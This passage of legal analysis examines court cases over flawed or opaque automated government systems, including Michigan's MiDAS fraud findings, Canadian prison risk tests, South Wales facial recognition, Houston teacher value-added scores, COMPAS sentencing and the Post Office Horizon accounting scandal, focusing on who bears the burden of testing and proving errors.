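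Averaged pay might suggest an overpayment, but fraud also requires intent. MiDAS inferred intent from a multiple-choice questionnaire, and certain answers, or no reply, led to a fraud finding. According to Justia's summary of an earlier appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the system sent the questionnaires to people's online accounts. Someone who had found a job and stopped claiming benefits had little reason to look there.

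Even people who opened the questionnaire were not told what they were suspected of. It said that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" had arisen, and warned of penalties for dishonesty, including fines of two to four times the overpayment. The later fraud notice said only that the person's actions indicated an intention to mislead or conceal. An accompanying notice explained the alleged overpayment. The person had 30 days to protest before the decision became final, after which the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

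The figure most often quoted about MiDAS is that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. It is usually traced to a state review of more than 20,000 cases, but the courts knew of that review only at second hand. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) cites a newspaper for the figure and says the agency did the study. It also cites a magazine's estimate that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The federal appeal court had attributed the 93 per cent to Michigan's auditor general. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), the claimants' lawyers conceded that the state had never produced the review and that they had taken the figure from news articles. Even if the figure is right, some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still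 have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings after employees reported that the system was classifying matters such as late filing as fraud. That November, the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

### Bauserman: damages from the state

Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed US$19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before reviewing the information he had sent. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and then returned the money. The Australian department later responded to Masterton and Amato in much the same way. But Bauserman was also claiming damages for how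 the agency had treated him, so the repayment did not end his case.

The state first argued that Grant Bauserman had sued too late. He had six months to bring his claim, and the Michigan Court of Appeals counted from the agency's notices, which made him about three months late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court counted from the day the agency took his property, which put him in time. The ruling helps people who learn of an automated decision only when their money is taken, though Karl Williams, one of the three named claimants, was too late even on that basis. When the case returned to the Court of Appeals, that court noted that Chief Justice McCormack had questioned whether such strict rules should apply to constitutional claims.

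The harder question was whether he could get damages. Michigan's constitution forbids the state to take a person's property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice and a chance to be heard. It specifies no remedy for a breach, and no statute provided for compensation. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it breaches their constitutional rights, except where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or where another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

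Justice Cavanagh, writing for the majority, reasoned that a right nobody can enforce is only an aspiration. Courts already order governments to stop breaching the constitution, although few of its provisions mention such orders, and she saw no reason to treat damages differently. She also held that the state is liable for its employees' breaches whether or not they were following an official policy. Such a claim is much easier to establish than misfeasance in public office, because the majority's test does not require claimants to identify an official who knew the system was unlawful.

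The agency argued that people already had an adequate remedy because they could appeal a fraud finding through several levels of review and then to the courts. The majority answered that the claimants were not asking for another decision on their benefits. The agency's reviewers could not decide constitutional questions or compensate people for the further losses a seizure had caused. Some people had also run out of time to appeal before they knew they might have a claim.

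Justice Viviano, dissenting, said that only the legislature may create a right to damages, because doing so requires weighing the cost to taxpayers. He thought the majority would call a legislative remedy adequate only if it matched what the judges would have designed. He also doubted that the claimants had shown a clear breach, since the agency had sent notices and both remaining claimants had appealed and won within months. He relied on *Schweiker v Chilicky* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court refused damages to people who had wrongly lost disability benefits, because Congress had set up an elaborate system of review.

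The same argument had weakened the Robodebt negligence claim, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected it by one vote. Bauserman's experience counts against it, because he promptly used the review system and the agency still took his refund. But the ruling may not help many others. Justice Welch, one of the four justices in the majority, expected damages awards like this to be rare, because the usual remedy when an agency fails to provide a hearing is to order one. She accepted damages here because the claimants alleged that the failure was systematic.

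The court sent the case back to the Court of Claims without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### Cahoo: officials and contractors

Patti Jo Cahoo and other former claimants sued in federal court in March 2017. States are generally immune from damages claims there, so the plaintiffs sued 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors. They used section 1983, a federal statute that allows people to sue those who breach their constitutional rights while acting with state authority.

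The officials argued that MiDAS had made the fraud findings and that no earlier case had dealt with a computerised system like it. In 2019 the federal appeals court rejected both arguments, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself", and let the due process claim continue.

By 2021 two of the contractors were still defending the case. CSG Government Solutions had helped plan and manage the project, and FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS by adapting its commercial software. The claimants had to show that each company was so involved with the state that the law should treat it as a state actor, that its work had contributed to their losses, and that those losses were foreseeable.

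The evidence against CSG was mostly its advice. The agency had relied on CSG to draw up the specification, which required a system that could decide all types of issue "without staff intervention". CSG also recommended averaging a person's earnings if neither the person nor the employer supplied credible figures, and advised emphasising that the agency could find fraud when someone did not reply. In CSG's favour, it had recommended a clearer questionnaire, which the agency did not adopt. Judge Lawson held that a jury could still find CSG responsible, because an agency that hires an expert will naturally tend to follow the expert's advice.

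FAST had a better argument, because it may have had little say over the agency's policies. The agency had decided to treat a failure to respond as fraud before FAST arrived. But FAST had configured almost the whole system, designed the templates for its letters, and promised that the product would comply with state and federal law. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the questions, and that dispute was for a jury to resolve.

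FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Judge Lawson replied that this defence protects a company that relies on a law a court later overturns. Michigan law at the time already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, so FAST could not claim that the law had changed.

CSG and FAST both denied being state actors. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), Judge Lawson accepted that a government contract alone does not make a company a state actor. But their employees had worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager. A vendor that sells a finished product and plays no part in its use would be harder to hold liable as a state actor.

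Judge Lawson's rulings on the claims against individual officials depended on what each had done. He dismissed three managers because there was no evidence that they had helped create the unlawful process. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, had advised against the rules that led to fraud findings, so he was not liable for those rules. But there was evidence that he and Moffet-Massey had approved the uninformative forms, and the judge let that claim go to trial.

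In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to end the case against both of them. US officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. Those cases required a hearing before a state cut off someone's benefits. But the four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS flagged them, and the agency took their money or refused them new benefits only months or years later, after the time for protesting had passed. The majority knew of no case that clearly condemned that procedure, and said it would have reached the same result if employees had done all the work by hand. The dissenting judge thought the harm occurred when the agency issued the fraud finding, and would have let a jury decide whether the questionnaire had given people a fair chance to respond.

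Judge Lawson refused in 2020 to let the claimants sue as a class, which hurt their case. A class could have included people whose benefits had stopped midway, for whom the law was clearer. Unlike in Robodebt, the court had to ask whether a notice had reached each person and how it had affected them.

Private companies do not have qualified immunity, so CSG and FAST remained in the case after the last officials left. The claims against them were still pending at the 2023 ruling, and no court had held either company liable. The appeal judges had not decided whether the forms were unconstitutional, so the companies could still dispute that too.

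### How the claims differed from Robodebt

A due process claim does not depend on whether the person owed the money. Two of the federal claimants, Khadija Cole and Kristen Mendyk, had signed court settlements admitting that they each owed the agency more than US$20,000. Judge Lawson let them continue because being denied a fair process is itself an injury, though he said the admissions would affect their damages. Chaplin's challenge gained him little because he had still been overpaid. The disadvantage of a due process claim is that an agency can respond to a complaint about notice by writing better letters and continue averaging income. Judge Lawson described income spreading in passing as "falsified evidence", but the claim before him was about procedure.

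The Michigan claimants could also seek compensation for more kinds of loss than the Robodebt claimants, who had little prospect of recovering for distress in negligence. Bauserman already had his money back, but damages for a constitutional breach can also cover further harm from the seizure. In the federal case, damages could include emotional distress, which claimants may prove by their own testimony without a medical expert.

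The Robodebt claimants sued only the Commonwealth. Unjust enrichment would have been little use against a software supplier, because the supplier does not receive the money taken from the people affected. Liability under Section 1983 depends on who helped cause the violation of rights, so a supplier can be liable even if it made no money from the seizures.

### How much the courts needed to know about the software

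The Michigan Supreme Court needed no evidence about the software to decide *Bauserman*. It had to assume that the allegations were true and determine whether they would justify damages, so a description of what the agency had done to people was enough.

The federal case required more evidence, but Judge Lawson's 2021 ruling did not depend on source code. He relied on the system's specification, the contracts, the consultants' advice, the forms, and testimony about who had approved what. Most of this evidence concerned the system's design, and the claimants needed it mainly because each of the people and companies they were suing denied responsibility.

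Records from inside the system affected individual claims, and they tended to help the defendants. Hyon Pak argued that a computer had decided his case, citing the word "batch" in his file. The judge dismissed his claim because other entries showed employees handling the case at almost every stage, and because he had received the agency's older, clearer questionnaires. Cahoo's file showed that someone had opened her online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding. She could not remember whether she had read the questionnaire, which was one reason the judge refused to rule in her favour without a trial.

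## Ewert, Bridges and the Houston teachers: agencies that could not vouch for their tools

Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS both spread a person's pay evenly over a period, and anyone who knew this could see why the results might be wrong. A claimant has a harder task if the deployer's estimates are usually right.

### A hypothetical: a model that is right nine times in ten

In a hypothetical version of Robodebt, the Australian department buys a vendor's model, trained on millions of real payslips, instead of averaging people's incomes. The model uses a person's yearly tax total, occupation, employer and age to estimate what they earned in each fortnight. The vendor says that 90 per cent of the estimates are accurate enough to give the correct benefit. Officers raise debts based on these estimates.

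In *Amato*, nothing in the officer's file supported averaging Amato's income. In the hypothetical, the officer has a figure for the fortnight in question, produced by a method that is usually accurate for individual fortnights, and a court might well accept it as probative. The claimant would then have to dispute how reliable that evidence was for someone like her.

The 90 per cent figure does not settle that. If the model makes one estimate for each of 400,000 people, 40,000 of the estimates are wrong. But most debts would cover several fortnights, as Amato's covered six. If the errors fell at random, the chance of getting all six right would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent, and roughly 187,000 people would have at least one wrong fortnight. If the model failed on the same people every time, only 40,000 would be affected, but all six of their fortnights would be wrong. The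 real number would probably lie between the two.

A model also tends to do worse on people who are rare in its training data or whose lives are less predictable. The invented figures below, for one estimate each, are consistent with the vendor's claim.

| Group | People | Correct estimates | Wrong estimates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular hours | 360,000 | 338,400 | 21,600 | 94% |
| Casual work with irregular shifts | 40,000 | 21,600 | 18,400 | 54% |
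| Everyone | 400,000 | 360,000 | 40,000 | 90% |

A student who works casual shifts in a café belongs in the second row, where the model is wrong almost half the time.

Accuracy can also mislead when few people owe anything. Suppose the department had overpaid only 40,000 of the 400,000, and the model correctly sorts 90 per cent of the overpaid and 90 per cent of the rest. It would flag 36,000 people who had been overpaid and 36,000 who had not, so half the debt letters would go to people who owed nothing.

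The department could find all this out by comparing the estimates with a sample of real pay records, but the student has only her own payslips. If they showed that her estimate was wrong, the department could cancel her debt and keep using the system, as it did with Masterton. To challenge the system, she would have to prove that it fails for people like her, or persuade a court that the department had a duty to test it on such people before relying on it. Courts in Canada, England and the United States have considered versions of the second argument.

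### Ewert: risk tests for prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, had assessed him with five tests for psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tests were not secret. The most important, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, is a list of 20 traits and behaviours, each of which an assessor scores from 0 to 2. But the developers of all five tests had worked mainly with non-Indigenous people, and Ewert complained that nobody had shown the tests worked on Indigenous prisoners.

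At trial in the Canadian Federal Court (*Ewert v. Canada*, 2015), Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, said the tests were more likely than not to work differently on Indigenous people. He could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, considered the tests valid, but the judge gave her opinion little weight. She had not disclosed that she had helped write the manuals for two of them.

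The checklist has two main parts, one covering traits such as "glibness and superficial charm" and the other covering past behaviour. The only study of the checklist on Indigenous inmates had found that the first part did not predict reoffending. Ewert's two assessments put him in the 100th and 98th percentiles on that part, and near the middle on the other. When another patient on a treatment programme falsely accused him of inappropriate behaviour, staff disbelieved his denial because of his psychopathy score.

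A statute required the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it used about a prisoner was as accurate as possible. The first appeal court ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tests gave false results, or were likely to. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges rejected that approach. They said he had to prove only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, though in practice he might have to show that it had some reason to doubt the tests.

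The service had known of the concern since 2000 but had done nothing about these five tools. The work was feasible, since the service had researched other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners. It had also told Ewert that it would get an outside opinion, but never did. The trial judge thought it "hardly practical" for one litigant to carry out the statistical studies that Hart described.

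The government argued that the statute only required the service to keep accurate records, and the two dissenting judges agreed. The majority replied that the provision covered "any information" the service used. The government had also defended the tests as objective and scientifically validated, which the majority took as a further reason to check them. The government also argued that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only a strong or weak predictor. The majority answered that the service then had to take steps to rely on scores that predicted strongly. A deployer could make the same argument about the output of almost any machine learning model, and a court applying a similar statute would probably give the same answer.

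Ewert won his statutory claim because research on the tests was missing, but he lost his constitutional claims for the same reason. To show that the tests were arbitrary, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting risk. To show discrimination of the kind he alleged, he needed evidence that the tests overestimated the danger those prisoners posed, and nobody had done the studies that might have supplied it.

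The Supreme Court declared that the service had broken its statutory duty, and said that the service must research the tests if it wished to keep using them. The declaration did not overturn any decision about Ewert, who would have to challenge each one separately by judicial review. He had abandoned his claim for damages at trial, and 18 years had passed since his first complaint. The duty came from one sentence in a prisons statute, so a person with a grievance against a welfare agency would need to find a similar provision.

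### Bridges: a police force and its supplier's secrets

Britain's Equality Act 2010 imposes a broader duty, requiring public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination in everything they do. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020), a Cardiff man relied on this duty before the English Court of Appeal to challenge police use of live facial recognition.

South Wales Police pointed cameras at crowds and used software from NEC to compare the faces with a watchlist. If the software reported a match, an officer looked at the two images before anyone acted. The police used the system about 70 times and scanned Ed Bridges twice, once at a protest, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a set of slides by a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty (Goulding, 2021). He was not on a watchlist and the police never stopped him. One of his complaints was that they had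 not found out whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities.

There was little evidence on that question. An NEC witness said the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces, from a wide range of ethnic groups. Bridges's expert, Anil Jain, replied that he could not say whether the software was biased without seeing the training data, which NEC kept confidential.

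The police could not compare error rates between groups from their own records either. They would have needed to know who had walked past the cameras, but the software almost immediately deleted the faces of everyone it did not flag.

The lower court held this lack of evidence against Bridges. According to the Court of Appeal, it saw "no particular reason" to assume that the software was less reliable for some groups, and noted that Jain had not said whether a human check could deal with any bias. The appeal judges disagreed, because the purpose of the duty was to make the authority find out whether the software was biased. They quoted an account that traced the duty to an inquiry into the police response to the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence. Under the earlier law, only those shown to have discriminated were liable. The new duty required authorities to examine their practices without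 waiting for someone to prove a case against them.

The judges accepted that NEC might have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but this did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their equality duty. The officer's check of each match was not enough either, partly because people also make mistakes when they compare faces. A deployer that buys an opaque system therefore cannot defend a claim under the equality duty by citing the vendor's confidentiality terms. It has to test the system some other way, have someone independent test it, or buy a different one.

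The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased, and its press summary says there was no clear evidence that it was. *PSED* (Goudie, 2020) reports that the judges described the duty as one of process rather than outcome, but said this did not make it less important, because a good process tends to produce better decisions and makes authorities accountable. A police force could therefore test its software, find a modest difference between groups, consider it properly and keep using the software without breaching this duty. The judgment leaves open how much testing is enough.

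Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) calls the result a narrow victory, because the court allowed the appeal on three of five grounds. The other two successful grounds concerned officers' discretion over whom to look for and where, and a defective data protection assessment. Bridges obtained a declaration, and the police could use facial recognition again once they had fixed these problems.

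Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the dilemma in *Bridges* as one of how to divide the burden of testing an algorithm between the government and the person affected. *Ewert* and *Bridges* both put most of that burden on the government. That seems right where the agency chose the tool and can arrange a test, and the individual can do neither. These rulings do not make every untested tool unlawful, because Ewert relied on concerns the prison service already knew about, and Bridges relied on evidence of bias in other facial recognition systems.

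### The Houston teachers: scores nobody could check

In Houston the complaint was more personal. Teachers wanted to check their own scores, whether or not the scoring system worked well on average.

From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which compare pupils' test results with those a statistical model predicts. The SAS Institute, one of the contractors the Michigan claimants later sued, calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

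A teacher's contract can count as property, which a US public body may not take away without due process. Earlier rulings in that part of the country required that a teacher facing dismissal receive reasons detailed enough to show any error in them. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not share them with the district or its teachers. Education Week (2017) pointed out that the district, like the teachers, therefore could not see how the scores were calculated or verify them.

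Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described the consequences in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017). The school district conceded that a teacher could not reproduce a score from the available information. The teachers' expert also failed to do so, despite seeing much more of the computer code than any teacher could. Even a known mistake was hard to correct, because the school district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

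The judge rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. Ewert's constitutional claim had a similar weakness. But the judge let the claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He did not think SAS should have to reveal its trade secrets. If a public agency made such serious decisions with secret algorithms that denied people due process, he wrote, the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

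This approach avoids a dispute over the source code, and after the expert's failure there was little reason to think that winning one would have helped. It also leaves the deployer to choose between persuading its vendor to disclose more and no longer using the scores for dismissals.

The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores as long as the scores could not be verified, and to pay US$237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. The court's decision is a modest precedent, because it is a pre-trial ruling by one magistrate judge and the district might have won at trial.

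The Houston reasoning would pose more difficulty for the hypothetical income model than *Ewert* or *Bridges* would. The department could satisfy a duty to take reasonable steps by testing the model on thousands of casual workers and publishing the results. It might still be unable to show one student why the model had estimated her income at A$600 for the second fortnight in May. If she had a right to reasons detailed enough to expose an error, showing that the model was accurate on average would not satisfy it. The department would probably have to let her replace the estimate with real pay records, or get the records itself.

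### Why Loomis lost

Eric Loomis also challenged a secret score and lost. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with similar people in a database. It rated him high risk on all three measures. The judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

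Wisconsin had never completed a study of whether COMPAS worked on its own population. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer said he had not designed it for sentencing, and he would not disclose the algorithm. Loomis argued that using COMPAS denied him due process because he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret calculation. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

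Loomis lost partly because the score had mattered less in his case. The sentencing judge had relied on other, independent factors and said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, whereas the Houston district could end a teacher's career over a low score. This does not fully explain the difference, because the Canadian prison service also considered Ewert's scores along with much else. But Ewert could rely on a statute that covered any information the service used, however much weight it carried. Loomis relied on a general right to be sentenced on accurate information, and no statute required the Wisconsin courts to validate the tool. He had to try to show that the score was unreliable without knowing how the company had calculated it.

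The justices also said that Loomis could check the score's inputs, because they came from his own answers and public records. This is the weakest part of their reasoning, because a person can confirm that the program has his age and convictions right without knowing whether it weighs them sensibly. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court did not understand COMPAS and that the lawyers at the hearing could answer few of the court's questions about how it worked.

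The court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may not rely on them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Sentencing reports must warn that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. These warnings are a poor substitute for testing, because a judge who reads that a score may be less reliable for Black defendants doesn't learn how far to discount it.

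The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The refusal did not endorse the decision, which binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### What later claimants have asked for

None of the successful claimants won damages, partly because an agency can breach a duty to test without harming anyone if the tool turns out to work. A claimant seeking damages has to show that the tool caused a loss, and may need the research that the agency neglected to do so. The Robodebt claimants could prove their losses with bank statements.

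Two Indigenous women, Martha Kahnapace and Aileen Michel, have sought damages for a group over the Custody Rating Scale, which the Canadian prison service has used since 1991 to help decide whether a prisoner needs minimum, medium or maximum security. Their claim quotes a 2004 study, commissioned by the head of the service, which found that one of the scale's two parts had no predictive value for Indigenous women.

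In *Kahnapace v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2023), a Federal Court judge refused to let the women sue as a class. Each prison's warden makes the final decision after considering many reports besides the score, so the judge thought a court would have to examine every woman's classification separately. At times, for example, the service had placed Michel at a lower security level than her score suggested. A deployer that leaves the final decision to a person can make the same argument about almost any scoring tool.

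In *Michel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that Michel's claim was badly drafted but allowed her to rewrite it and apply again. The judges thought a court could decide for the whole class whether the scale discriminated against Indigenous women as a group. Under Canadian equality law, a practice can discriminate against a group without harming every member, and some legal authority supported giving a remedy even to members who were not personally harmed. *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive* (Schofield, 2025) reports an estimate by Michel's lawyer that the class has about 1,000 members.

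The ruling establishes only that the claim is arguable. If it succeeds, it will go further than *Ewert*, because the group could seek compensation for a tool's results as well as a declaration that the service should have studied it. Like some claims against companies, it would also rely on results to show discrimination. An agency worried mainly about damages might then prefer not to test its tools, because the 2004 study is among the claimants' best evidence, while the service's failure to study the tests used on Ewert led only to a declaration.

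A similar case is pending in Ontario, where lawyers allege that a provincial security rating program discriminates against Black prisoners. Goldblatt Partners' *Newell v Ontario* (2026) says the court will consider in April 2027 whether the case can proceed as a class action.

In England, the next major challenge to facial recognition left the duty to test with the police, where *Bridges* had put it. London's Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy under human rights law, arguing that it gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom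 to look for. Two High Court judges dismissed the claim in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026).

The claim did not rest on the equality duty, so the judges did not have to decide whether the force had tested its software adequately. They said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted" (quoted in Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the judgment, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that the claimants were set to appeal.

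## The Post Office Horizon cases: when claimants had to look inside

Unlike the claimants described so far, the sub-postmasters who sued Britain's Post Office had to prove that a computer had miscalculated. Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches, often from their own shops. The Post Office, a state-owned company, made them cover money that its accounting software, Horizon, recorded as missing. They believed that much of this money had never existed, and to prove it they had to find out what the software had been doing.

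### How a shortfall became a debt

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by the IT company Fujitsu. Staff entered each transaction at the counter, and Horizon worked out how much cash the branch should hold. If Horizon's figure was £12,000 and the sub-postmaster counted only £10,000 in the safe, the branch had a shortfall of £2,000.

According to CMS's *More than friends*, the Post Office used two standard contracts and would not negotiate either. One made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own or their assistants' negligence, while the other made them liable for any loss, however it arose. Both required them to make good shortfalls. At the end of each trading period, a sub-postmaster had to accept Horizon's figures to keep trading. The screen offered a choice between paying the shortfall at once and "settling centrally", which the Post Office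 treated as accepting the debt. Anyone who disputed the figure had to ring a helpline.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned repeatedly for help and then refused to pay the shortfall. The Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer and could not identify a fault in Horizon. In 2007 a judge treated the accounts he had signed as binding unless he could show they were wrong, and ordered him to pay about £26,000 plus about £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

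Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence (Mayer Brown, 2025), and some went to prison. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

### The contract judgment

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants sued the Post Office as a group. The court divided the dispute into stages and began with the contracts. The Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment* counts 23 points common to all or most of the claims.

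The Post Office maintained that sub-postmasters were responsible for shortfalls unless they could prove otherwise, according to Estates Gazette's *How contracts put good faith to the test*. Justice Fraser rejected this in the English High Court's *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (2019). He held that the sub-postmasters' contracts were "relational", meaning long-term arrangements that depend on trust, and that they included an unwritten duty of good faith. This duty barred the Post Office from conduct that reasonable and honest people would find commercially unacceptable, as Linklaters' *English High Court considers "relational contracts" and implied duty of good faith* explains. Among other things, the Post Office could not demand repayment until it had investigated fairly and established that the shortfall was a genuine loss. A sub-postmaster who signed off the accounts did not thereby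 accept a disputed shortfall as a debt.

Justice Fraser needed no technical evidence to decide any of this. He read the contracts and heard the Post Office's staff and six of the claimants describe how the two sides had dealt with each other. His conclusions would hold even if Horizon had never made a mistake. Amato's barristers had made a similar complaint about the burden of proof.

But the ruling did not establish that any particular shortfall was false. The Post Office could still argue that Horizon was reliable and that a shortfall it showed was therefore good evidence of a real loss. Claimants who wanted their money back, or who had criminal convictions, had to answer that argument.

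### The software judgment

The second trial opened in March 2019. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, the court had to decide how the system worked and how reliable it was, including whether it contained bugs, errors or defects. Each side had an expert, Jason Coyne for the claimants and Robert Worden for the Post Office.

The experts worked mostly from records of how Horizon had behaved. These included more than 200,000 incident reports and the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu's support staff described recurring faults and how to handle them. The experts also studied design documents and records of changes Fujitsu had made to live data.

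The Dalmellington bug shows why a sub-postmaster could not have found the cause of a shortfall alone. In October 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash from one branch to another. The screen did not close when she pressed Enter to record its arrival, so she pressed it again. Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches, going back five years. Only someone with records from the whole network could recognise the pattern, because from inside one branch the shortfall looked like a clerk's mistake or a theft.

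The experts agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) covers each alleged bug and the years in which it occurred. Justice Fraser concluded that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, in both the original Horizon and the online version that replaced it in 2010. He called the original "not remotely robust", though he thought the version in use by 2019 was much better.

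Worden's main argument for the Post Office was statistical. He estimated that the chance of one known bug affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month was about two in a million. Horizon would have needed about 50,000 such bugs for the chance of being affected by any of them to reach one in ten. Justice Fraser rejected the analysis because of its assumptions. A simpler objection is that the claimants were not a random sample of branches. They sued because they had shortfalls they could not explain, so a low average rate across all branches is a poor reason to doubt their claims.

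The court also had to decide whether Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts from its own offices. The Post Office had publicly denied this for years. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done it, and a Fujitsu witness who disputed Roll's account had to correct his own statement. Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the original system, some of those changes would have looked as if someone in the branch had made them.

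### Getting the records

The claimants asked for the Known Error Log before the case had properly started. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and that, because it belonged to Fujitsu, the Post Office could not be made to hand it over. The log was among the most important evidence in the trial. In October 2019, three months after the hearings ended, the Post Office disclosed that Fujitsu had kept thousands of earlier versions of the log's entries, contrary to what Fujitsu had previously told the Post Office.

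A vendor's involvement is a particular problem for claimants who have to prove how a system behaved. The sub-postmasters had to prove this about Horizon, so they lost time whenever the Post Office said that a document was Fujitsu's. In *Bridges*, by contrast, the police had a legal duty to investigate the software, so NEC's secrecy counted against the police.

Fujitsu also kept an audit store, a secure record of everything entered in each branch, down to the keystrokes. It was the best available evidence of what had happened on a particular day. Sub-postmasters had no access to it. The Post Office could request extracts, but had to pay extra beyond a fixed number of requests a year. It often demanded money from sub-postmasters without looking at the extracts.

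Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, report the judge's criticisms of how the Post Office ran its case. They represented the claimants, so they are not neutral, but the judgment supports their account. Ten days into the second trial, the Post Office accused Justice Fraser of bias over his comments about its witnesses in the first judgment, and asked him to step down. He refused, the Court of Appeal declined to intervene, and the trial did not resume until June.

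### A faulty rule and a faulty execution

Horizon was meant to calculate how much cash a branch should have by adding what came in to the opening balance and subtracting what went out. This basic rule was sound, and any shop uses it. The sub-postmasters complained that Horizon had executed the rule incorrectly, counting some transactions more than once and losing others.

Robodebt's rule was faulty, so Amato's debt was unlawful even though the department had done the division correctly.

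One test of which kind of claim someone has is to imagine that the software did exactly what its designers intended. Amato would still have had a case, but a sub-postmaster who complained of a false shortfall would not, so that claim required examining the system. Many disputes contain both kinds of claim. In the contract judgment, the court condemned the rule that an unexplained shortfall was the sub-postmaster's debt. In Michigan, income spreading was a rule the agency had chosen, while MiDAS's treatment of late filing as fraud may have been an error in execution.

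The pattern of results could not replace a technical inquiry either. By Mayer Brown's figures, there were 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, and more than fifty a year afterwards. Somebody at the Post Office should have asked about the increase much sooner. But better accounting software would also catch more thieves, so the Post Office could read the increase as proof that Horizon worked. Someone had to examine the records to find out whether Horizon was catching more thieves or making errors.

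This was slow and very expensive. The claimants began their case in 2016. The High Court took 964 numbered paragraphs and a separate technical appendix to answer the Horizon questions. The parties had settled for £57.75 million a few days before the judgment. About £46 million of that went to the claimants' legal costs and the return owed to the company that had funded them, leaving an average of roughly £20,000 per claimant. The government later set up a separate scheme to compensate them properly. By comparison, the approved costs in *Prygodicz* were A$8.4 million.

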